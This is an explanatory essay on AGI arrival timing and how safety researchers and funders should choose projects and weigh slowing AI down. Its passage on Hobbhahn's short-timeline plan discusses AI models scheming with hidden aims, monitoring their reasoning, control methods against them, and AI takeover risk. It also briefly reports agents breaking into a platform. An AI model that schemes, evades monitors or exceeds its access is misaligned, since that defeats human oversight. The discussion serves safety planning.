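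In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time until AGI is technically possible, which depends largely on how hard AGI is to build, from a deliberate pause afterwards. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system, so the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year, before progress slows again. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years.

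But if people could also shorten the ten years, Bostrom would skip them entirely and keep only the pause, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By his rates, this would raise the chance of extinction at launch from 16% to 26%. He accepts the higher risk because more than a fifth of the people alive today would die during the ten years. The best launch date is as late as year ten only if the risk starts at about 95%.

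So by Bostrom's accounting, the extra years safety research gets if AGI is hard to build usually do more harm than good. The risk in his model does fall every year, so someone can accept that time makes AGI safer and still want AGI soon.

The conclusion depends on leaving out future generations, who would never exist if a catastrophe happened. Bostrom says in a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to analyse existential risk but left it out for length. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects to this omission and doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a very long life. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a risk.

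Attitudes to risk matter as much as the choice of whose lives to count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the highest chance of extinction a benevolent planner would accept if AI raised economic growth to 30% a year. The limit is about 0.0028% with fairly strong risk aversion and a 3% discount rate, and far higher with low risk aversion.

### Who will be in the lead

A safety method is only useful if the people who build AGI use it, and a longer wait could change who builds it. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post imagined three companies with the most powerful models, one of which, Anthropic, put its automated research into safety. About a third of all automated research would then be on safety. Two years later, two more large companies and three startups with little interest in safety might have caught up, reducing the share to an eighth.

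In the race between safety research and AGI, ten extra years stopped helping once the chance that developers would use the safety method fell to 70%. If developers' willingness to use it fell nearly as steeply as the share in this comment, a longer wait would do harm.

McAleese expects more computing power to have a similar effect, because cheaper chips would let small labs build superintelligence. Such labs may have no safety staff and are harder for inspectors to find. McAleese would therefore prefer to slow hardware progress, which would delay AGI and limit how many groups could build it. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern them.

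Ownership of AI computing power has recently become more concentrated, though. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent chips to others, so the number of developers could still grow, but the owners could refuse to rent to careless ones. There are more likely to be many small developers if AGI turns out to depend on a new idea and need few chips.

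America's lead over China could also disappear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A technical stall would have much the same effect as a voluntary halt, so China could catch up if leading American companies were stuck for a year. If both countries pause instead, the gap in ability stays the same, but more computing power lets the follower close it faster. After a two-year pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's level in secret.

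These numbers are illustrative, and the follower in Gan's model has fewer chips than the leader. With equal computing power, the follower would need only 4.4 months to catch a leader that had stopped, even without a pause beforehand. A long wait gives China time to develop its chip industry, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow a rival's progress in algorithms. A leader only a few months ahead has less time to stop and fix a safety problem.

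Governments will probably have more control over AI if AGI takes longer to build, because they will have more time to see its military and economic value. They can force careless companies to follow rules, which safety researchers cannot do. But Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push the work into the military. He expects less openness there, perhaps less competent alignment work, and a greater risk of coups.

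Today's safety researchers have unusual influence because a few companies lead AI development and some of their staff share the researchers' concerns. Over a longer wait, safety researchers would probably lose some of that influence to ministries, armies and newer companies. Growth in safety research could make up for this if the people it trains go to work in those places.

### Better institutions and lost credibility

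Negotiating laws and treaties takes years, and so does changing experts' minds. Byrnes notes that the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins have rejected basic arguments about AGI safety for years, despite knowing the replies to their objections. As the field matures, it should also get better at naming specific problems, and a company is more likely to postpone a launch to solve a specific problem than in response to a general warning. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

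Some gains would take several decades. McAleese suggests that genetic engineering might produce people far more intelligent than anyone today. They would speed up both AI and alignment research, but alignment might benefit more because it depends more on foresight and less on trial and error. A war between great powers during those decades would make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to take risks with AI.

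Warnings can also become less effective over time. Bostrom points out that people who call for a pause lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help.

Both problems are worse if AGI is hard. If TED-AI has not arrived by 2035, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 may still have been reasonable, but many people will remember only that the date passed. Safety researchers would then have less influence in the years when their work is most useful. They can limit the damage by giving probabilities for late dates as well as early ones, and by supporting measures worth having whether AGI arrives early or late.

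How much institutions learn also depends on the kind of delay. If AGI is late because each improvement is difficult, the public and lawmakers get many years with steadily more capable systems, and lawmakers can write rules in response to real accidents. During an imposed pause, they would have more time with existing systems but no experience of stronger ones. Bostrom worries that a sudden advance after the pause would reach a world that had not learned to live with systems of intermediate capability.

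## Choosing projects when the arrival date is uncertain

A researcher can choose a safety project without first settling when AGI will arrive. They can estimate what each project would achieve for each plausible arrival date, then weight those estimates by how likely each date is.

Let p(t) be the chance that AGI arrives t years from now, and let L(t) be the project's leverage, meaning the good it does if AGI arrives then. The project also has a payoff delay of d years, the time between starting it and its having an effect. It achieves nothing if AGI arrives sooner, so its expected value is

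V = sum of p(t) × L(t) over every t greater than d.

As an invented example, suppose a year of someone's work does 2 units of good if AGI arrives in 2028, 1 unit if it arrives in 2035 and half a unit if it arrives in 2045. If these dates have chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, they contribute 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 units, for a total of 0.95. The least likely date contributes the most. Suppose the same person could instead spend the year on a project that takes five years to produce results and does 1.5 units of good if AGI arrives on either of the later dates. This project does no good if AGI arrives in 2028, but its expected value is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.20 units, so it is the better choice.

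If a project does the same good for every date after it pays off, the formula shortens to

V = L × S(d),

where S(d) is the survival chance, the probability that AGI has not arrived by the time the project pays off.

Both formulas assume that a project is worthless if it finishes even a day late, which is slightly too strict. Jurkovic (2024), in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, expected people to keep contributing for about a year after AGI, so work that finishes a few months late might still be useful.

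### Why early dates might deserve extra weight

People who favour early dates usually argue that few others are preparing for them and that the risk of AI takeover is higher if AGI comes soon. A rough calculation shows how much the lack of preparation matters. Suppose each doubling of the total work on AI safety does the same amount of good, so that an extra person-year is worth less the more work there has been. Growth of 10% a year would bring the field's total from about 10,000 person-years now to 13,600 in three years or 27,500 in ten. An extra person-year is then worth about twice as much if AGI is three years away as if it is ten years away. At 25% growth, it is worth about three times as much.

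A higher risk leaves more room for improvement, but only if the work can still change the outcome. A reader of Jurkovic's post asked whether the outcome was already settled if AGI was so close. Jurkovic replied that an early date might make the outcome harder to influence, but would also make each additional person a larger share of the total effort. Nobody has measured either effect well. In the extreme case from harsimony's companion post, where no quick approach can work, leverage at early dates is zero however few people are preparing for them.

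*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents a similar argument for governments to prepare early. A country that hasn't prepared when transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s could face severe harm. If a country prepares in the 2020s and transformative AI arrives in 2050, it has only put testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring in place early, and these are useful anyway. The same review objects that people overlook the downsides of preparing too much because they are spread out and slow to appear. The argument could also justify almost any spending, because supporters of any safety project can point to a small chance of catastrophe. This is a fair objection to using the argument alone, since a government comparing projects still needs to estimate how much each one would reduce the danger.

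In January 2026, Forethought replied to the case for early dates. It argued that longer timelines give the field time to grow and to learn what the problems are, which can raise leverage more than neglect lowers it. It also thought people had overlooked how good the future would be if they avoided a takeover.

### What avoiding a takeover is worth

We can picture the expected value of the future as the area of a rectangle whose width is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and whose height is the value of the future if people avoid it. Research that prevents takeover widens the rectangle, and the gain is the extra width times the height. Work that improves the future in other ways, for example by preventing coups carried out with AI, makes the rectangle taller, and the gain is the extra height times the width.

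The height may depend on when AGI arrives. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's note, each estimated it for three cases, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. As a simplification, they measured the value of the future by the chance that it is nearly the best possible, and calculated that chance by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there being no takeover and on everything in the rows above it going well. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first and MacAskill's second.

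| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reconcile different values | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

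Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can resist, and gives the United States 85%. Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% if China has the advantage and 22% if the United States has it. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. For 2045, the risk if the United States has the advantage falls to 7%, but China's chance of gaining the advantage rises to 50%. The middle date does best because it avoids much of the danger of a coup during a fast takeoff and comes before authoritarian governments have as much influence as they would in 2045.

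Taylor and MacAskill disagree most about values. MacAskill gives some weight to the view that very few moral outlooks would lead to a nearly best future. This makes MacAskill's totals three to five times lower than Taylor's, but it has little effect on the choice between dates, which depends only on ratios.

Let R be the cut in takeover risk that a person can achieve for a given date, and H the value of the future for that date. Work aimed at 2027 and work aimed at 2035 do equal good when

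R(2027) × H(2027) = R(2035) × H(2035).

Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to cut risk by H(2035)/H(2027) times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. This ratio is 0.27/0.21, or 1.29, on Taylor's figures and 0.068/0.044, or 1.54, on MacAskill's. For someone who could remove one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 case, 2027 is the better target only if they could remove more than 1.29 points there on Taylor's figures, or more than 1.54 on MacAskill's.

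Aiming at 2045 instead of 2035 requires a 93% larger cut on Taylor's published figures and a 58% larger cut on MacAskill's. But the four probabilities Taylor lists for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 would reduce the 93% to about 75%.

Taylor and MacAskill have serious doubts about these numbers. They call several of them guesses they cannot explain, and they initially expected later dates to be better. They say that a slightly different model, or making the estimates on another day, could easily have put the shortest timeline first. For example, if Taylor had put the chance of reflecting well in the 2027 case at 65% instead of 50%, the table would show no advantage for 2035. We can reasonably conclude that the value of the future belongs in the calculation, but not that 2035 is the best date to aim for.

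Leverage also leaves out how likely each date is, which affects the answer much more than the choice between Taylor's figures and MacAskill's. Someone who thinks AGI is three times as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 should aim at 2027 even if they can cut risk in that scenario by only half as much as in the 2035 one. Someone who thinks 2027 is only a third as likely as 2035 should aim at 2027 only if they can cut risk about four times as much in that scenario.

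### Advice for researchers and funders

Forethought recommends that different groups plan for different AGI arrival dates. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early dates, because they can probably reduce risk more by doing so. Funders should aim closer to 2035, because it takes time to build organisations that can spend large sums well. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should aim at about 2045. Their work only matters if there is no takeover, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely if AGI arrives later. This last recommendation is tentative, since safety researchers may have less influence over AGI developers by then.

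The value of some projects also depends on when AGI arrives. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AGI is near, as are investments in today's leading AI companies, which could lose their lead or their value during a longer wait. Outreach to school and college students has little effect by 2027 but could have a lot by 2045. The same applies to supporting candidates for junior political office, who may later hold more influential posts, and to building a safety community in China. Some of this slow work has to start now, even if most people are right to focus on earlier dates.

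When Forethought published this advice, nearly two years remained until the end of 2027, but by December 2026 that had fallen to 13 months. A researcher who had a good two-year project in January 2026 but hasn't started it can no longer finish it before the early date.

### Hedging against early arrival

Ord objects to picking a single date. When he wrote *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top experts gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared. Ord compares officials who choose whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Officials also can't wait for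 certainty, because the uncertainty will probably last until only the crudest responses are still possible.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by putting somewhat more effort into early dates than their probability alone would justify. Betting on early arrival would mean neglecting later dates. For example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and a given percentage increase in preparation does twice as much good if AGI arrives early as it does if AGI arrives late. Also suppose that preparation for early and late dates is separate, and that each doubling of either kind does the same good as the last. The best split is then in proportion to probability times benefit, which is 0.3 × 2 to 0.7 × 1, or 0.6 to 0.7. The field should therefore spend 46% of its effort on the early case, which is well above 30% but still less than half.

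People who already work on making AI go well do a lot of hedging, so Ord's call for more of it is not aimed at them. He suspects that some of them have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date, though he admits that this is hard to judge without knowing everything they work on.

Some technical research programmes already divide their work between early and late arrival dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes "anytime" measures, which developers can apply whenever they need them, from foundational research that could take many years but might make AI much safer. It says AI could plausibly match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before 2030, so it recommends that developers have the anytime measures ready. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar division. Its short-term project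 is to train an existing model further so that it can estimate how much harm a user's request might cause in the worst case. Its long-term project is to build a new kind of system, called Scientist AI, with much stronger safety guarantees, and developers would still have the estimator if that system weren't ready in time.

### Why a five-year book keeps most of its value

After publishing *The Precipice*, Ord thought there was no time to write another book before transformative AI arrived. He now thinks he gave that worry too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an impact, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and let readers respond. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so S(5) is 0.80, and the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline.

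The same reasoning applies to the other slow projects on Ord's list, such as building a movement or making a major career change. He gives two examples from his own experience. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", Ord did not know what Dafoe meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

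These examples show how much a slow project can achieve when it has enough time. They are weak evidence of how often that happens, because Ord chose successes and all of them had at least the ten years they needed. Estimates of a slow project's value must therefore also include the survival chance, which may have fallen since March. If someone now puts the chance of arrival within five years at 60%, the book keeps only 40% of its value.

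Ord also accepts that direct work on AI safety is more valuable now, while few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing late. Taking both into account, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time. A person's best option is often several times better than their next best, so it can lose half its value and still be the better choice.

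Planning for a later arrival date affects more than how long projects can run. A plan that depends on today's companies, politicians or public opinion may not work in 2035, and one that is impossible today may work by then. Ord would also be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is currently in charge, and would spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

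### Comparing a quick project with a slow one

Suppose project A does 1 unit of good after one year and project B does 3 units after eight, but each does so only if AGI has not arrived by then. If the chance that AGI has not arrived is 0.95 after one year and 0.60 after eight, A's expected value is 0.95 and B's is 3 × 0.60, or 1.80, so B is better. These chances are close to Ord's. His 20% chance of arrival within five years and his median of 12 years imply a roughly two-thirds chance that AGI will not have arrived after eight.

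With survival chances of 0.75 for A and 0.20 for B, A is worth more, at 0.75 to B's 0.60. A would also be worth more in the first comparison if neglect doubled its value, at 1.90 to B's 1.80. Doubling is plausible, given the rough calculation from the field's growth.

The November 2026 forecasts reduce the value of both projects. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so A would keep between 0.35 and 0.65 of its value. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, expects much later dates. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029, and his median for full automation is 2040. A straight line between those two points gives a survival chance of about 0.64 after eight years.

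| Forecast | Survival, 1 year | Survival, 8 years | Value of A | A doubled for neglect | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Ord's | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Shorter timelines | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Half weight on each November forecast | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.11 |

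The result depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's figure of 0.10 after eight years, which is an assumption. B is three times as valuable as A if finished in time, so it is the better choice whenever its survival chance is more than a third of A's. If A's chance is 0.50, B needs more than about 0.17. In other words, if AGI has not arrived within a year, B is better when the chance of it not arriving in the next seven years is more than one in three.

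So a forecast of danger in 2027 favours projects that take only a few months. Suppose project C does 0.6 units of good after three months and has a survival chance of 0.95. It would be worth 0.57 units, more than either A or B on the AI Futures Project's forecast. Such a forecast doesn't by itself favour A over B, because an AGI that arrives within the year makes both useless. The choice between them depends on the chance of AGI between 2028 and 2034, which gets much less attention.

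The bottom row suggests how someone who doesn't fully trust either forecast might choose. The slow project is still the better choice if neglect makes no difference, but not if neglect doubles the value of quick work. That person would gain more from finding out how many people already do each kind of work than from studying another timeline.

The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose there is a one in five chance of an agreement that delays AGI for more than eight years, and that the survival chances are otherwise still 0.50 and 0.10. Overall, they rise to 0.60 and 0.28, and B again scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.60. The AI Futures Project itself wants such an agreement, and its plan, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, would postpone superintelligence until 2040, leaving plenty of time for an eight-year project. People who expect AGI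 in 2027 but think a long delay is reasonably likely should therefore keep some slow projects going.

### Plans for AGI within a few years

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, asks what researchers should do if they have almost no time. He imagines a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He thinks an AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and he assumes that safety techniques will improve steadily until then, without breakthroughs.

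Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals. The company must protect its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, because other safety measures are of little use once someone else has the model. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). If the company can trust that AI, it could use it to do a century's worth of safety research in under a year to prepare for stronger systems.

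The most urgent part of the plan, which Hobbhahn calls layer 1, has six components:

- Developers should keep models reasoning in text that people can read and that reflects the real reasons for a model's actions. Hobbhahn would accept double the running cost for ordinary uses and five times the cost for dangerous ones.
- They should monitor that reasoning and the model's actions in detail. Simple detectors that read a model's internal signals are so cheap that a company could run thousands at once.
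- They should develop control methods that still work if the model is scheming and its reasoning is unreadable.
- Researchers should learn how scheming develops, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it.
- They should build tests to check whether the monitoring and control work.
- Companies should protect their buildings, networks and research secrets.

Layer 2 contains better versions of existing alignment training, fundamental research, published safety plans and a stronger safety culture. Hobbhahn wants fundamental research to continue but considers it "too risky of a bet" for a two- or three-year plan. In the formula's terms, fundamental research may have high leverage, but its survival chance is too low.

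Even this plan includes slow work, because some of the security measures a company needs when AI takes over its research take several years to develop. The company has to begin them before they seem urgent. Hobbhahn doubts that anyone could implement the strictest published recommendations within two or three years, and wants companies to choose the most important ones.

Hobbhahn acknowledges that the plan adds safeguards without evidence that they fail for different reasons. He also acknowledges that it is inconsistent, since a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay twice as much for readable reasoning. He published it mainly to provoke better plans.

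A commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not act in time. Someone who expected them to act would choose different projects, such as demonstrating dangerous abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies and deciding what the other companies should do if one pulls far ahead. The commenter thought the US government's response was very uncertain and noted that ChatGPT had increased official interest in AI more than many people expected.

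Jurkovic's 2024 post shows how hard that response is to predict. In its scenario, the US government imposes oversight close to nationalisation on AI companies in late 2026, and AGI arrives by the end of 2027. By early December 2026, the government had not imposed such oversight. Jurkovic's median date for AGI moved later after 2024, then returned to about the end of 2027 following METR's report on Anthropic.

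*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) is a much more drastic successor to these plans. Jurkovic's median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence is perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that timeline, if the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe would in many cases require a pause or much slower development within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic argues that most people in AI safety without technical jobs are working on projects that will produce results too late, and that they should either persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California's government to make them. Jurkovic considers lobbying in Washington worth trying only if there is an incident about ten times as serious as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform.

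Technical staff outside the companies should measure how much AI is speeding up research and investigate incidents, so that people deciding on a pause have evidence and a way to check compliance with it. Staff inside the companies should give those investigators access and time. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, in case nobody slows down.

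Hobbhahn assumed a race between companies and asked what technical work could be done in the time available. Jurkovic, whose forecast leaves a third as much time, considers a successful technical plan too unlikely to rely on and tries to postpone the deadline. That is sensible if the forecast is right, because technical work quickly loses value once there is too little time to finish it. But if the forecast is wrong, Jurkovic's advice is riskier than Hobbhahn's. Better monitoring would still be useful in 2035, whereas people who demand an immediate pause would face the loss of credibility that Bostrom warns about.

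Other recent forecasts leave one-year projects more time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. On that estimate, a project that takes a year would still keep two-thirds of its value. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when AGI takes longer. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

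### Five kinds of work

**Doctoral study.** Suppose someone can either take a research job now and do 1 unit of work a year, or spend five years on a doctorate, doing half a unit a year, and then do 2 units a year. After t years, where t is at least five, the job has produced t units and the doctorate 2.5 + 2 × (t − 5). The doctorate catches up after seven and a half years. In the worst case, AGI arrives just as the student graduates, and the student has done 2.5 units less than they would have in the job. If AGI arrives at Ord's median of 12 years, they have done 4.5 units more.

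On Ord's distribution, the doctorate is the better choice if it doubles the person's output. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, there is a nearly 90% chance that the job is better. The job also starts sooner, while the field is more neglected and work counts for more. In 2024, Jurkovic advised skipping preparatory steps wherever possible, for instance by applying directly to an AI company instead of first working elsewhere for the credentials. A student who has already started a doctorate can choose a thesis that produces useful papers in its first year, and can leave if the forecast arrival dates move earlier.

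**Founding an organisation.** A new organisation usually needs a year or more to raise money and hire people, and it does the most good after it has grown. It therefore suits the later arrival dates that Forethought recommends to funders. On shorter timelines, a founder who hires experienced researchers mostly moves them between teams, since the field has far more money than senior staff. Founding one then makes more sense if it can do something existing organisations cannot, such as inspecting AI companies independently, and can produce its first results within months.

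**Foundational theory.** If Soares is right that some chains of conceptual work take 25 years, they have very roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing before AGI arrives, based on Ord's distribution. To be worth starting, they would need to do about three times as much good as quick work if finished, which is quite possible if alignment cannot succeed without them. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, they would need to do many times more. Theorists can shorten the wait by preparing work for AI systems to finish. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers who expect AGI soon might do almost nothing but conceptual work and write 100 project proposals for AI to carry out, though he hasn't thought the idea through. This would work only if someone could tell good results from bad ones.

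**Safeguards for current systems**, such as monitoring, control and security, can be useful within months, so they lose the least value if AGI arrives early. If AGI takes decades, a change of paradigm could make some of them obsolete. Their value also depends on whether companies use them, so Jurkovic advises researchers outside the companies to multiply a project's importance by the chance that people inside will adopt it. For example, an outside team's method that would do 3 units of good but has a 20% chance of adoption has an expected value of 0.6. An inside team's method that would do only 1 unit but has a 70% chance scores higher, at 0.7, before accounting for time.

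**Policy work** can take anywhere from a few months to a whole career to have an effect. Briefing a state official might affect a decision next spring, while helping someone win a junior office could take 15 years to matter. People who expect AGI soon should prefer the briefing, but they can also guard against being wrong about the date by preparing policies in advance. Hobbhahn's commenter wanted to have detailed proposals ready, including ways to check that companies and countries follow the rules, in case governments suddenly became much more worried about AI. Such a proposal takes months to write but little effort to keep up to date, and a government could use it after an accident in 2027 or 2037.

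## Gaining time by slowing AI development

A government with a policy ready could use it to slow AI development, which would give safety research more time even if AGI turns out to be easy to build. Katja Grace argued for trying this in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts in December 2022. Some people who feared extinction had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Grace tentatively thought some attempt to slow it was worthwhile, but her firmest claim was that people should judge slowing AI by the same standard as designing a safe superintelligence.

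Grace uses "slowing down" to include cutting funding for AI in general, moving people and money from risky projects to other research, and halting a particular kind of work until researchers are confident it is safe.

### Grace's replies to objections

Grace argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies, contrary to the common assumption that somebody will always build them. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though it might make the country more competitive and no explicit agreement prevents it. These examples show that restraint is possible, but the commercial pressure was much weaker than it is for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn $100 billion a year from AI, a sum nobody was earning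 from cloning.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that coordinating the whole world looks extremely hard. Grace answers that coordination doesn't have to mean a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. If building AGI would probably kill the builder too, spreading accurate information could deter many of the people who would otherwise build it. Stigma could deter some of the others, as could similar laws that countries pass separately. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, but admits having little evidence.

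Another objection is that appeals for caution slow only the developers who listen. Grace points out that a careful developer's victory is worth little if nobody knows how to make the system safe. Still, one company can delay AGI only to a limited extent. If the leader stops for D months and the next company, L months behind, keeps its pace, AGI is delayed by only the smaller of D and L. A leader that stops for six weeks when its rival is a month behind delays AGI by one month and loses first place. If the follower relies on the leader's ideas, as in Gan's model, the delay is somewhat longer.

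### When racing is the best choice

People who oppose slowing down often describe AI development as an arms race. Grace tests the comparison with a simple game. Each of two players has 10 units of wealth, and building AI costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. There is also a chance p that AI destroys both players' wealth if anyone builds it. Grace works out the cases where p is 0, 50% and 100%, and the general payoffs are:

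| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If p is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, as in an ordinary arms race. If p is above 90%, holding back is always better. Between those values, the best choice is to do the same as the rival.

Grace made up these numbers, and human extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research project. If extinction costs 100 units instead of 10, building against a rival who holds back is worthwhile only if p is below about 8%. But the 90% threshold for joining a rival already building doesn't change, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. People who take extinction more seriously therefore have a much stronger reason not to start a race, but they have a stronger reason to stay out of an existing one only if joining makes catastrophe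 more likely. At this higher cost, when p is 50%, joining is the worse choice if it raises the risk by more than four percentage points.

Grace also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and has somewhat worse judgement. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning, but half of that safety work helps the rival. The player does best by working only on safety, even though most people would probably race here. This is because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory for either side. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work.

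Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider two purely self-interested countries deciding whether to race. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, then change them one argument at a time.

| Argument added | Neither races | You race alone | You hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
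| The winner may not gain control | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Adding the danger of a race makes the outcome worse when both countries race, but racing is still each country's best choice.

The third row covers doubts about whether the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival. The rival could also steal the leading model. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would stop the most capable states. A rival that feared domination might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If a fast takeoff left nobody in control of the AI, no country would have the advantage.

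Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point, but this is barely true. With their numbers, a country that races loses nothing if its rival holds back and gains 1 if its rival races, so it should still race unless it is certain that its rival won't.

The last row makes the most difference. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above one third. In Grace's game with p at 50%, q would have to be above 80%. Neither threshold is an estimate, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their payoffs to matter and Grace's payoffs are made up. In both games, though, holding back makes sense only if a country is confident enough that its rival will too.

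Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race to AGI. They think no country is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In 2025 they saw no race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries.

They also consider deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. This could gain time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers work without large, visible data centres. If projects became too secure to sabotage, countries could only threaten missile strikes, and one might attack a data centre because of a false report. They leave open whether deterrence is worth the danger, and prefer agreements that countries can verify and enforce.

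### Early or late delay

A one-month delay gives safety researchers an extra month whenever it happens, but a later delay gives them more advanced AI to study and use. An early delay allows more time for theory and field-building, while a late one allows more time to study systems close to the dangerous ones and to use those systems to help with the research.

A small model can compare them. Let v be the value of a month of research once near-AGI systems exist, relative to a month just before. Let s be the factor by which the field grows while those systems exist. Then

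value of a month's delay late in that stage = v × s

value of a month's delay before it begins = v × s − (v − 1).

The early delay is worth more than a single early month because the field keeps growing during it, so slightly more people are available at every later stage. With v at 10 and the field growing by 21% a year, the values in early months are:

| Time with near-AGI systems | Early month of delay | Late month of delay |
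|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 years | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| 10 years | 58 | 67 |

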